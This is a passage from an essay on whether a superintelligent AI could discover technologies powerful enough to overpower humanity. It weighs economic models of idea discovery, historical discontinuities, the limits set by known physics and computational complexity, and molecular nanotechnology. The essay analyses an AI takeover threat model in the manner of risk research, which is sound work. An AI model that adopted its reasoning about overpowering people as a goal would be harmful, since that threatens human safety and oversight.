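According to Jones, the economist George Akerlof responded to an early seminar on these calculations by agreeing that the number of combinations was huge but asking whether most of them weren't like chicken ice cream.

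In Jones's model, each recipe has a productivity drawn at random from some distribution, and people use only the best recipe they have found. Jones proves that, for any continuous distribution, after people have evaluated $K$ recipes, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about $1/K$ for large $K$, apart from some random variation. After a million recipes, the next one has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of being the best yet.

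The size of the improvement does depend on the distribution. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal or the exponential, very good recipes become rare extremely quickly. In a Pareto distribution, which has a thick tail, enormous outliers are much more common. The best of $K$ recipes grows roughly as

$$Z_K \approx \frac{\ln K}{\theta}\ \text{(exponential)} \qquad\qquad Z_K \approx K^{1/\beta}\ \text{(Pareto)}$$

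where $\theta$ and $\beta$ are constants that set how thin the tail is. Suppose humanity has evaluated a billion recipes and an AI evaluates a million times as many. With the exponential distribution, the AI's best recipe is about 1.7 times as good as ours. With a Pareto distribution and $\beta = 2$, it is about a thousand times as good. Two people could agree exactly on the number of untried combinations and still disagree completely about whether any of them is overwhelmingly powerful.

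Jones has some evidence for thin tails. If ideas came from a Pareto distribution, a constant number of valuable new ones each year would be enough for steady economic growth. With thin tails, each new idea is a smaller improvement than the last, so steady growth requires more and more of them. The yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have risen substantially. This supports the sceptics only to a limited extent, because it concerns the ordinary improvements that drive economic growth. A weapon could be an extreme outlier in destructive power and hardly affect productivity.

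Jones's calculation also treats recipes as independent draws, whereas chemists expect similar molecules to behave similarly and skip whole families that look hopeless. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, whom *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* quotes, thought that useless combinations never entered an inventor's mind. An AI with better judgement could skip more. But the economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl, whose model the article describes, argue that with enough components, no AI, however good, could search all the combinations efficiently.

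### Phenomena hidden in known theory

Some technologies can be discovered using only existing knowledge. *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) gives the example of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages over a line that anyone can tap. Before the 1970s, nearly everyone assumed that the two people would first have to share a secret key. In a public-key system, each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps private a second key, the only one that can unlock it. The best-known version relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard. The other mathematics it uses dates largely from the eighteenth century, so the necessary number theory was available for about two hundred years before the system was invented.

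Nielsen calls this the discovery of a new phenomenon that was "in some sense lying hidden" within existing ideas about computation and cryptography. He expects that many more such phenomena are hidden in the theories we already have, and that a superintelligence will eventually find many of them, though he says he can't be sure.

Cryptography is a favourable example because its inventors could check the idea with pencil and paper. The behaviour of matter is harder to work out. Nielsen notes that after about twenty years of active research on water from first principles, physicists still could not, as far as he knew, derive the standard equations of fluid flow from the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. If a theory's consequences are that hard to derive even for a familiar liquid, a great many of them must still be unknown. This difficulty is also a reason to doubt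 that anyone could find them quickly.

People's guesses about how many powerful technologies are undiscovered seem to depend on their training. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) suspects that many economists find the risk from superintelligence unconvincing because they have less feeling than physicists and chemists for the potential of the physical world. He adds that physicists and chemists often have poor intuitions about economics and scarcity, and he grants that it is reasonable to demand a detailed argument instead of one subculture's intuition.

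### What evolution could not reach

Living things also suggest how much remains undiscovered, because they contain machinery that human engineers cannot yet match. Some algae, for example, are solar-powered cells about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double in number in less than a day. Anything a cell does is physically possible, so biology sets a lower bound on what technology could do. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the true limit is much higher, because natural selection is a poor way of searching for designs.

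Natural selection works through mutations that spread one at a time, and each must usually help its carriers, or at least not harm them much, before the next arrives. Suppose a useful structure requires five genes, none of which helps without the other four, and 10% of a population carries each gene. The chance that one animal has all five is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. Because the combination is so rare, and breeding breaks it up again in the next generation, it has almost no chance of spreading.

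The giraffe's laryngeal nerve shows how natural selection can preserve an inefficient design. The nerve runs about fifteen feet, from the brain down the neck, around the main artery near the heart, and back up to the throat. In fish, the equivalent nerve takes a direct path to the gills. Rerouting it in a giraffe would take several simultaneous changes, each useless without the others, so the detour grew with the neck. An engineer could make all the changes at once. Natural selection is also slow. Even a mutation with a large reproductive advantage of 3% takes an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, and 94% of such mutations die out before they spread.

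This is strong evidence that evolution has missed some designs. People have already found several, including wheels on axles, steel and radio. It is weaker evidence that engineers could make something that is better overall than an organism. Steel is stronger than flesh, but flesh repairs itself and grows from food, and an artificial organism that had to survive in the wild might need the same compromises. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that there may be "some situational reason" why animals never grew iron-plated hides, though they doubt that such reasons explain the general pattern.

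Nielsen also argues that an arrangement of molecules would not have to be very complicated before it became extremely unlikely to have occurred by chance anywhere on Earth. The example is Ice-9, a fictional form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. It is solid at room temperature and turns any water it touches into more Ice-9, so a single crystal freezes the oceans. Nielsen is responding to people who find it reassuring that molecules in the oceans have collided for billions of years and would have formed such a crystal by now if one were possible. Although this long natural experience is good evidence that a simple disaster won't happen by accident, it gives little reason to think that nobody could design a complicated one.

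He adds that something a little like Ice-9 has happened. About 2.4 billion years ago, some bacteria evolved the modern form of photosynthesis and began releasing oxygen, which was very likely poisonous to many other living things and caused a mass extinction. This new chemistry transformed the planet, though far more slowly than Vonnegut's Ice-9.

### Are discoveries getting harder?

If powerful technologies were plentiful and easy to find, a growing number of scientists should find them faster and faster. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested something close to this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology, or of the whole economy, divided by the number of researchers. The number of components on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s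 this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity had halved about every 13 years since the 1930s, falling by a factor of about 41.

A later study challenges this interpretation of the numbers. Teng reports that Fort and colleagues (2025) found that researchers now produce more patents each than they used to, but a given amount of patenting comes with less economic growth. On that account, ideas are as easy to find as ever, but growth has become harder to achieve. This does little to help the argument from undiscovered technology, which depends on a few very large discoveries, not many small ones.

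The cause of the decline in research productivity matters more than the decline itself. One explanation is that people have already made the easiest discoveries, in which case a superintelligence would also be left with the harder ones. Another is what the economist Benjamin Jones called the burden of knowledge in a 2009 paper. Scientists have to learn more than their predecessors did before they reach the frontier, so they start later and specialise more narrowly, and fewer of them can see connections between distant fields. An AI that had absorbed every field would largely avoid this problem, which comes from the limits of human brains and careers. Either explanation, or a mixture of the two, could account for the overall decline.

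Progress in a field can also stall and then resume when somebody finds a new approach. Crawford argues in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"* that some areas of innovation may slow down, but history suggests that people will keep discovering new ones. For example, the record temperature for superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, rose by an average of 0.41 degrees a year until 1987, and then by 5.7 degrees a year after researchers turned to an unexpected class of ceramics. Measuring research productivity in 1985 would have revealed little about this later progress.

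### Moonshine and polywater

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed as a law that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. Two of the standard examples are better than most because the scientists gave reasons for their claims.

The astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote in 1901 that a flying machine able to carry even one person from place to place would require discovering some new metal or force. The Wright brothers flew two years later with wood, cloth and a petrol engine. Newcomb had misjudged what a good designer could do with known materials.

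Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said in 1933 that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine." He was right about the reactions he knew, which took more energy to produce than they gave back, but he didn't know of one that could sustain itself. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of one that same month, in which each neutron that hits a nucleus releases more than one new neutron, and the first reactor ran in 1942. Rutherford's mistake is relevant to the argument about superintelligence because he was the world's leading expert and still dismissed a powerful technology for lack of a single fact about nature.

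Scientists have wrongly declared things impossible fairly recently. Grace (2020) writes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that physicists understood the leading theory of superconductivity, published in 1957, to rule out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1987, researchers found a material that superconducted at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero.

Some reported breakthroughs have turned out to be mistakes. In the 1960s Soviet chemists reported a thick, stable form of water that condensed in very thin glass tubes. Western laboratories began studying this "polywater", and in 1969 a scientist warned in the journal *Nature* that it might convert ordinary water on contact. By 1973 even its main proponent accepted that the strange properties came from impurities. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had achieved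 nuclear fusion in a tabletop cell at room temperature, but most laboratories that tried could not reproduce their result. In July 2023 a South Korean team reported that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure. Within weeks other groups had traced its most striking behaviour to an impurity, copper sulphide.

Counting such stories is a poor way to estimate anything, because writers are much more likely to retell experts' mistakes than their correct dismissals, such as patent examiners' rejections of perpetual-motion machines. Suppose experts dismiss 1,000 proposals as unworkable, and ten of them would have worked. If writers retell all ten mistakes but only five of the 990 correct dismissals, readers will see experts fail two times out of three, when the true error rate is 1%. Famous false alarms are also a biased sample, because most failed claims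 never make the news.

A bias in the other direction gets less attention. We learn that experts were wrong to dismiss a technology only when someone ignores them and succeeds. If everyone believes a mistaken dismissal, the technology stays undiscovered and the dismissal looks correct. The observed error rate among dismissals is therefore a minimum, and nobody knows how much higher the real rate is.

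### Sudden jumps

AI Impacts tried to go beyond anecdotes by measuring how often technology makes a sudden leap. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest structure and the power of explosives. For each new record, the researchers calculated how many years of progress at the previous rate it represented. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, a jump to 800 would be 100 years' progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. They called a discontinuity large if it exceeded 100 years, and robust if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with a well-established trend.

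They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, of which 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events accounted for all of those:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the SS *Great Eastern*, a huge Victorian steamship
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German long-range gun of the First World War
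- nuclear weapons
- intercontinental ballistic missiles
- the superconductor of 1987

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large robust jump. That figure is far too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that they collected about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty, and chose among them based on how likely a jump seemed and what data was available. They describe the result as a loose upper bound. *a prior for technological discontinuities* started from a separate sample of 50 technologies and found 12 with big jumps. Its author guessed that a third of those would count as large and robust on closer inspection, which gives 4 out of 50, or 8%, and thought even that might be too high.

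Most of the ten events are poor examples of an unforeseen technology. Grace associates only nuclear weapons and the superconductor with a substantial advance in basic science. Missiles were a jump in speed because an unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, which is far faster than any aeroplane. Grace thinks someone watching the trend in rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted this.

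Jumps were also most common in what AI Impacts calls *features*, qualities that are good to have but aren't the main point of the product, such as a ship's size. The 16 trends in features averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the smaller and less certain ones, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. An extreme value on one measure often brought little practical advantage. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, but they were small and could not reliably hit a target smaller than a city.

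Nuclear weapons are the one event on the list that closely fits the argument. Over roughly a thousand years, the most powerful explosives had become about four times as powerful by weight. The first atomic bombs were then thousands of times more powerful than TNT. By the time physicists understood that such a weapon was possible, building one was already worth a huge effort, so there was no long period of weak early versions to serve as a warning. However, AI Impacts found no clear reduction in the cost of a given amount of explosive force, and the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

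## What do the known laws of physics rule out?

Neutrons are part of ordinary matter and drive the chain reaction in nuclear weapons, but physicists identified them only in 1932. The physicist Sean Carroll argues that we now know all the particles and forces that affect matter under ordinary conditions. He first said so in a blog post, *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood* (2010), and gave the full argument in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021). If he is right, a superintelligence is very unlikely to gain power from a new force of nature.

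### Why a new force would be useless

Carroll's claim concerns what he calls the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity but leaves out extreme conditions such as black holes. He doesn't claim that physics is nearly finished, and he cites dark matter as proof that physicists don't yet understand all of particle physics.

People once trusted Newton's law of gravity just as firmly, and it turned out to be slightly wrong. But nothing in the law indicated where it would fail. It might have failed for very strong gravity (as it does), for very weak gravity, for fast objects or for antimatter, and physicists could find out only by experiment. The Core Theory, by contrast, is a quantum field theory, in which particles are vibrations of fields that fill space. Such a theory has a built-in limit, expressed as an energy per particle. Suppose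 unknown physics begins above some energy $\Lambda$. Some of its effects on a process at a much lower energy $E$ only change the values of constants that physicists have already measured. The rest are corrections that shrink in proportion to $E/\Lambda$ or faster.

Physicists have explored particle collisions up to about $10^{11}$ electron volts (eV). Carroll compares this with the energies of familiar processes:

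| Process | Energy per particle |
|---|---|
| Motion of a proton in a speeding bullet | 0.01 eV |
| Bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 eV |
| Fusion of two heavy forms of hydrogen | 18 million eV |
| Carroll's generous upper limit for everyday life | 1 billion eV |
| Energies that colliders have explored | 100 billion eV |

For a chemical reaction, $E/\Lambda$ is less than one part in ten billion. The estimate assumes that the corrections aren't multiplied by enormous constants. Carroll calls this an expectation, not a theorem, though experiments also constrain the corrections.

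There could still be particles that nobody has detected. But a particle can affect everyday life only if it interacts with ordinary matter, and colliders should be able to make any particle that does. This follows from *crossing symmetry*, a property of quantum field theory which implies that if an unknown particle X can bounce off an electron, then an electron and its antiparticle can annihilate each other and produce an X and an anti-X.

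Physicists at CERN, near Geneva, looked for such particles by measuring the decay of the Z boson, a heavy, short-lived particle. Each additional kind of light particle would give the Z another way to decay and so shorten its life. They expressed the result as a number of kinds of neutrino and got 2.984, with an uncertainty of 0.008, which is close to the three known kinds. This rules out an unknown particle that has less than half the Z's mass and interacts with matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Even neutrinos interact very weakly. About $10^{21}$ of them pass through a person in a lifetime, and roughly one hits an atom.

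Colliders could have missed heavier particles, but they must be rare, or astronomers would have noticed their gravity. Each litre of space in our part of the Solar System can contain no more than about three particles heavier than $10^{11}$ eV.

A new force might also come from a field that acts weakly on each particle but adds up over large objects, as gravity does. Experiments show that any such force with a range of more than a tenth of a millimetre is weaker than gravity. At a range of a thousandth of a millimetre, the force could be a billion times stronger than gravity, but it would still have only $10^{-27}$ of the strength of electromagnetism. An AI therefore could not use an undiscovered field to affect people's brains from a distance, and it would have to use light, sound, chemicals and other known means to influence them.

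A superintelligence could build machines that reach energies beyond everyday conditions. Carroll's separate answer to this is that the particles still to be found fall into two groups. He says some take accelerators costing billions to produce and decay within about $10^{-21}$ seconds, before light could cross a hundredth of the width of an atom. The others interact so weakly, in his view, that nobody could manipulate them. He thinks the pion, discovered in 1947, was arguably the last discovery in fundamental physics that engineers put to use. Physicists have found many particles since then, but technology has advanced by handling the earlier ones better.

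### What Carroll's argument leaves open

Knowing the laws that govern atoms is very different from knowing what atoms can do. In *Seriously, The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life*, a reply to his first critics, Carroll compares this to the difference between knowing the rules of chess and being a grandmaster. He lists high-temperature superconductivity, consciousness and how to cure cancer among the things physicists don't understand.

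So his argument excludes most routes that rely on new physics, but hardly any that rely on new arrangements of ordinary matter. Everyday objects consist of electrons and about 254 kinds of stable atomic nuclei, which can be arranged in more ways than anyone could count. The tenth-century observer's air conditioner is one such arrangement, as are all drugs, viruses and computers.

Some arrangements are nevertheless impossible to reach by a given method. No chemical reagent turns lead into gold, for example, because a chemical reaction only rearranges the electrons around atoms, which involves a few electron volts per atom. Turning lead into gold requires removing three of the 82 protons in each lead nucleus, which takes millions of electron volts. We can therefore be confident, without examining any recipe, that even an arbitrarily clever chemist would fail. Particle accelerators can turn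 lead into gold, but only in minute quantities and at great expense. Because a limit on one method may not apply to another, a sceptic who uses this kind of reasoning has to show that the limits they cite cover every method available to the AI.

### Energy, heat and the speed of light

Since energy is conserved, an AI would need a source for all the energy it used. Nielsen asks what would happen if somebody accelerated a single electron to $10^{60}$ eV and aimed it at the Earth. This is far beyond known theory, and the physicists who answered him disagreed about what would happen. But the Sun takes about 13 million years to give off that much energy, which is reason enough to dismiss such a weapon without knowing what the electron would do.

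Conservation of energy is less useful for ruling out processes that release energy already stored in their surroundings, such as a forest fire started by a match. Nielsen rejects the argument that large-scale destruction must require a large input of energy, because a process that spreads by itself needs only a trigger.

The second law of thermodynamics says that total disorder never decreases. It implies that erasing one bit of information must release at least $kT\ln 2$ of heat, where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. This minimum, called Landauer's limit, allows about $3\times10^{20}$ erasures per joule at room temperature. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note they describe as rough, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill assume ten erasures for each arithmetic operation, which gives a ceiling of $3\times10^{19}$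 operations per joule. Today's chips perform about $10^{13}$, so computers could become about three million times more efficient before reaching that ceiling. Designs that avoid erasing information might go further.

Davidson and colleagues also estimate that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. These limits are firm, but they are too high to stop an AI from overpowering people who are far from reaching them.

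Nothing travels faster than light, so a signal takes at least 67 thousandths of a second to get halfway round the Earth. A chip that switches a billion times a second goes through 67 million cycles in that time, so an AI spread across the planet could not think as a single, tightly connected mind at full speed. The delay would make little difference in a conflict with humans, who take longer than that to react to anything. The speed of light matters much more for expansion into space.

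### Problems that are easy to check and hard to solve

A computer can check a completed Sudoku grid almost instantly, but finding the solution may take far longer. A problem is in *NP* if a computer can check a proposed solution in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and it is in *P* if a computer can also solve it that quickly. *NP-complete* problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of them.

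Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, that is, that P ≠ NP. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that the question was still publicly open in late November 2026. That month, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI had just proved VP ≠ VNP, a related statement about algebra that researchers had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the main problem.

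A limit on superintelligence has to cover every possible computer, including quantum computers. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson states it as the *NP Hardness Assumption*, which holds that there is no physical means of solving NP-complete problems in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of their size. The best general quantum method would reduce a search through $2^{100}$ possibilities to about $2^{50}$ steps, but the number of steps would still grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Aaronson's earlier paper *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* gives a concrete version of the assumption, that no physical procedure can reliably determine within $10^{80}$ seconds whether a given network of $10^8$ points contains $10^7$ points that are all linked to one another.

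If so, a superintelligence could not simply pick the best of all possible designs. Nielsen notes that many technical design problems are at least loosely like this, because good answers are easier to verify than to find.

The consequence is milder than it sounds, because hardness in this sense concerns the worst cases and exact answers, while an engineer usually wants a design that is good enough. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow argues in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) that AI and other advances in computing already provide most of the good things people expected from P = NP. The time needed to solve hard problems may also grow more slowly than experts assumed. In October 2026, as the blog *Computational Complexity* by Fortnow and Gasarch reported, OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, which states that the time needed for a standard NP-complete problem about logical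 formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables $n$. Growth can be much slower than exponential and still eventually outgrow every fixed power of $n$, as $2^{\sqrt n}$ does. At $n = 1{,}000$, $2^n$ is about $10^{301}$, while $2^{\sqrt n}$ is about 3 billion, a number of steps that an ordinary computer can handle.

Unknown physics could in principle provide a better computer. No experiment has yet shown that gravity follows quantum rules. In *Semiclassical Gravity Efficiently Solves NP-Complete Problems*, Fox, Karamchedu and Mygdalas (2026) worked out what would follow if it does not, and if it acts on matter in the simplest way proposed. A quantum computer can prepare a particle in one of two almost identical states, depending on whether a problem has a solution. Ordinary quantum mechanics never moves these states further apart, but gravity of this kind would widen the gap a little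 each time it acted on the particle. If the gap doubled each time, a gap of $2^{-1000}$ would become easy to measure after about a thousand repetitions.

Fox and colleagues take this as evidence that gravity is quantum, because they consider such computing power implausible. That inference can persuade only someone who already accepts the hardness assumption. Still, the example suggests how strange the missing physics would have to be to give a superintelligence a shortcut.

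### The empty sky

Astronomy offers some indirect evidence about what technology can do. An enormous number of planets exist, many of them billions of years older than the Earth, yet we see no sign of other civilisations. This is the Fermi paradox, and faster-than-light travel would make it harder to explain. A civilisation a billion light years away that set out half a billion years ago could have reached us by now only if it travelled at least twice as fast as light. Since nobody has arrived, such travel is somewhat less likely to be possible. The same goes for any other technology that would let a civilisation spread or make itself visible across great distances.

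Suppose we start by giving faster-than-light travel a 1% chance of being possible, and we expect to see an empty sky 10% of the time if it is possible and 50% of the time if it isn't. Seeing an empty sky then lowers the chance to about 0.2%, by Bayes' rule. But if we are alone in the universe, the sky would be empty whether or not faster-than-light travel is possible, so seeing it empty shouldn't change our estimate.

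The argument applies even less to the technologies discussed here, because a method of overpowering one planet need not be visible from another. The sky would also look just as empty if civilisations tended to discover something that destroys them.

### Would nature have done it already?

Before CERN switched on its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared that its collisions might create a tiny black hole, or an exotic kind of matter that converts everything it touches. Physicists answered that nature had been running the same experiment for billions of years. Cosmic rays, which are mostly protons and other nuclei from space, strike the atmosphere constantly. When one with energy $E$ hits a stationary proton, whose own mass is equivalent to an energy $mc^2$, the energy available to make new particles is about

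$$E_{\text{available}} \approx \sqrt{2\,mc^2\,E}$$

A cosmic ray needs about $10^{17}$ eV to match a collision at the LHC. Detectors have recorded some above $10^{20}$ eV, and collisions at these energies have not destroyed the Earth.

This reply has a gap, because whatever a cosmic ray creates moves fast and might fly straight through the planet, while something created in a collider could be slow enough to stay. Physicists therefore also pointed to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop such particles and have survived for billions of years. The Earth's survival is also biased evidence, since nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed, but we would notice if dense stars kept disappearing.

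The argument works because proton collisions are simple. They differ in almost nothing but energy, so every kind of collision the collider can produce has already happened in nature. Discussing Ice-9, the imaginary crystal that freezes the oceans, Nielsen replies that a designed structure may be too complicated ever to have formed by chance.

A rough calculation shows how unlikely random trials are to produce one particular complex structure. The oceans contain about $5\times10^{46}$ water molecules. If each of them tried a new arrangement a trillion times a second for four billion years, there would have been about $10^{76}$ trials. A structure with 100 parts, each of which can be in any of ten states, has $10^{100}$ possible arrangements. If only one arrangement is right, the chance that any of the trials produced it is about one in $10^{24}$. A small protein has even more possible arrangements,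 because it has about a hundred parts and each can be any of twenty kinds.

Nielsen's point is stronger for a complex machine than for ice-9. A crystal repeats one simple pattern, and its molecules tend to fall into place by themselves, so a dangerous crystal is much more likely to form by chance than a dangerous machine with a hundred different parts.

Nielsen also considers how fire would sound to someone who had never seen it. It feeds itself, moves extremely fast and can destroy areas the size of countries. He thinks fire might have come close to being a recipe for ruin if the air had much more oxygen, but adds that we probably wouldn't exist if enormous firestorms were common. Our safety from fire may therefore partly reflect that only fairly safe planets have observers. Observing distant stars can't correct for this bias when a process needs air, water or life.

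### Every earlier generation was wrong

Proponents of strong uncontainability can answer Carroll with history. In *Physics of Everday Life* (2019), Fortnow suggests that the leading minds of many periods, from the ancient Greeks to the physicists after Newton, would have made the same claim. A commenter on his post retells the story that in 1874 a professor advised Max Planck, later a founder of quantum theory, against studying physics because almost everything had already been discovered.

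Carroll answers that people in 1900 could have known better, because physicists could not explain why the Sun shines or why tables are solid. Today he knows of no everyday phenomenon that conflicts with the Core Theory, and he says a single one would refute him. The known failures of present-day physics, such as dark matter and the Big Bang, are all far from ordinary experience.

A pseudonymous blogger objects in *We Know All the Laws Underlying Everyday Phenomena* (2010) that this argument works for 1900 but not for 1880, when physicists did not fully understand the Sun but had no evident reason to think they needed new laws. The blogger still thinks Carroll is probably right. The objection is also weakened by the fact that the Sun was a recognised puzzle. In the 1860s the physicist William Thomson calculated that its known sources of energy would probably not have lasted 100 million years,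 and many geologists thought the Earth was older than that.

The history also supports Carroll in one way. Newton's mechanics failed at high speeds, at tiny scales and in strong gravity, where nobody had tested it, but it still gave the right answers about bridges. Past errors are therefore good evidence that the Core Theory will fail somewhere, but much weaker evidence that it will fail at energies where experiments have already confirmed it. Engineers did benefit greatly from the physics that applies in those previously untested conditions. Fortnow gives the example of GPS, which depends on relativity. But relativity dates from before 1947, and there has been no comparable case in the decades since.

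Carroll admits that his argument could fail, since it assumes quantum mechanics, relativity and *locality*. Locality implies, among other things, that the force from an object is the sum of the forces from its parts. Without it, the same particles might produce a new force when arranged as a brain but not as a melon. As far as he knows, nobody has investigated this carefully, and he sees little reason to. This loophole matters most here because a superintelligence would presumably build arrangements of matter that no experiment has tested. But it deserves a very low probability until somebody finds evidence for it.

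### Which technologies remain possible

A critic who calls a technology physically implausible is therefore right if the technology would create energy from nothing, and almost certainly right if it needs a new force that engineers could use. The objection has much less support from physics when known laws permit the technology and experts only doubt that anyone could make it work. The ceramic superconductors of 1987 surprised physicists even though they contained only familiar atoms. Nuclear fission, which chemists discovered in 1938, was also new behaviour in known particles.

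Excluding the routes that need new physics lowers the chance of success less than one might expect. In the earlier example of 100 independent routes with a 1% chance each, if 30 depend on undiscovered forces or particles, excluding them lowers the chance that at least one works from 63% to about 51%. The other 70 depend on how ordinary atoms behave in arrangements nobody has made, and chemists and engineers can seldom calculate that behavior from the fundamental laws.

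## What does the dispute over molecular nanotechnology show?

Molecular nanotechnology would arrange ordinary atoms in new ways, so it does not depend on undiscovered physics. It is also the only proposed route that scientists have examined in technical detail. They have calculated what it could do, argued for decades about whether it could work, and tried the first steps in the laboratory.

### Feynman's calculation

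The idea goes back to a lecture the physicist Richard Feynman gave at the California Institute of Technology in December 1959. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, Feynman (1960) described a field in which little had been done but "an enormous amount can be done in principle".

In one example, Feynman estimated that all the books ever written contain about $10^{15}$ bits. At 100 atoms per bit, storing them would take $10^{17}$ atoms, which would fit in a cube 1/200 of an inch wide, about the size of the smallest speck of dust the eye can see. Feynman knew that 100 atoms per bit was a cautious figure, because DNA uses only about 50.

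Engineers have since come much closer to it. According to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a two-terabyte memory card stores 1/57 as much data as Feynman's cube, in a block about 0.6 millimetres wide. Its data is roughly 6,000 times less dense than the cube's, but the card stores ten million times as much as the largest computers of the 1950s.

Feynman checked that known physics allowed such a memory and that living cells already did something comparable, and he did not need to know how to build one. This kind of reasoning supports the Existence step, but it doesn't show how long the engineering will take, and in this case more than sixty years have not been enough.

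### Drexler's factories

The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and developed it in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), he describes *Nanosystems* as the more conservative book, arguing only that a certain range of manufacturing systems is feasible in principle.

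Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. In *mechanosynthesis*, a machine would instead hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot, so that a bond forms only there. Drexler imagines desktop factories in which conveyors carry molecules to tiny positioning devices, which join them into small parts. Larger devices then join the parts into products.

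According to a review by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, *Nanosystems* claims that each device would perform more than a million operations a second, with a precision of about a tenth of a nanometre, less than the width of most atoms. It also claims that a factory would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours).

A kilogram of carbon contains about $5\times10^{25}$ atoms. If each operation adds one atom, a device adds $10^{10}$ atoms in 10,000 seconds, so the factory needs about $5\times10^{15}$ devices. Nobody could make that many one at a time, so it matters that the factories could build more factories. A single device would become about that many after 52 doublings. *Nanosystems* also claims that production systems could double in under 10,000 seconds, and at that rate the 52 doublings would take about six days.

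Proponents offer the ribosome as proof that something like this is possible. Ribosomes build proteins in every living cell by following instructions in a strand of RNA and joining small molecules called amino acids in the order given. Some of these proteins then make harder materials, such as bone and wood. Programmable molecular factories that help make copies of themselves therefore already exist, and neither heat nor quantum uncertainty stops them from working.

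A ribosome works in water and produces a flexible chain that folds up by itself, whereas Drexler's mature factories would be dry and would build stiff solids by placing each piece. Yudkowsky and Soares think that proteins could build the first crude manipulators, which could then build better ones. They consider it almost certain that some genome could produce a device that handles individual atoms, and say that evolution would have missed it because half a manipulator arm is useless. Drexler also favours starting with soft biological materials. The physicist Richard Jones, whom Open Philanthropy interviewed, agrees that the soft approach is more promising but doubts that it would ever lead to hard machines. The ribosome is an example only of the soft kind, so it doesn't show whether soft machines could build hard ones.

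### An artificial red blood cell

Drexler's work inspired other *exploratory design*, in which an engineer calculates how well a machine would perform even though nobody can build it yet. The best-known example is Robert Freitas's 1990s design for an artificial red blood cell, which Yudkowsky and Soares discuss. *Species Respirocytes* (Freitas, 2000) describes a sphere one thousandth of a millimetre wide, made of 18 billion precisely arranged atoms. It would carry oxygen as compressed gas, draw power from sugar in the blood, and contain chemical sensors and a tiny computer.

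The design depends on how much pressure the sphere can hold. Freitas calculated that a vessel made from a single crystal of diamond or corundum would withstand 100,000 atmospheres. A textbook formula gives a rough check. In a thin hollow sphere with radius $r$ and wall thickness $t$, an internal pressure $P$ stretches the wall with a stress of

$$\sigma = \frac{P\,r}{2t}$$

If the wall is a tenth as thick as the radius, the stress is five times the pressure. At 100,000 atmospheres, or about $10^{10}$ pascals, the stress is $5\times10^{10}$ pascals, the minimum strength that *Nanosystems* claims for its strongest components. Freitas used only 1,000 atmospheres, which left a hundredfold safety margin, and still got the 236-fold gain in oxygen delivery mentioned earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares say this would let you hold your breath for about four hours.

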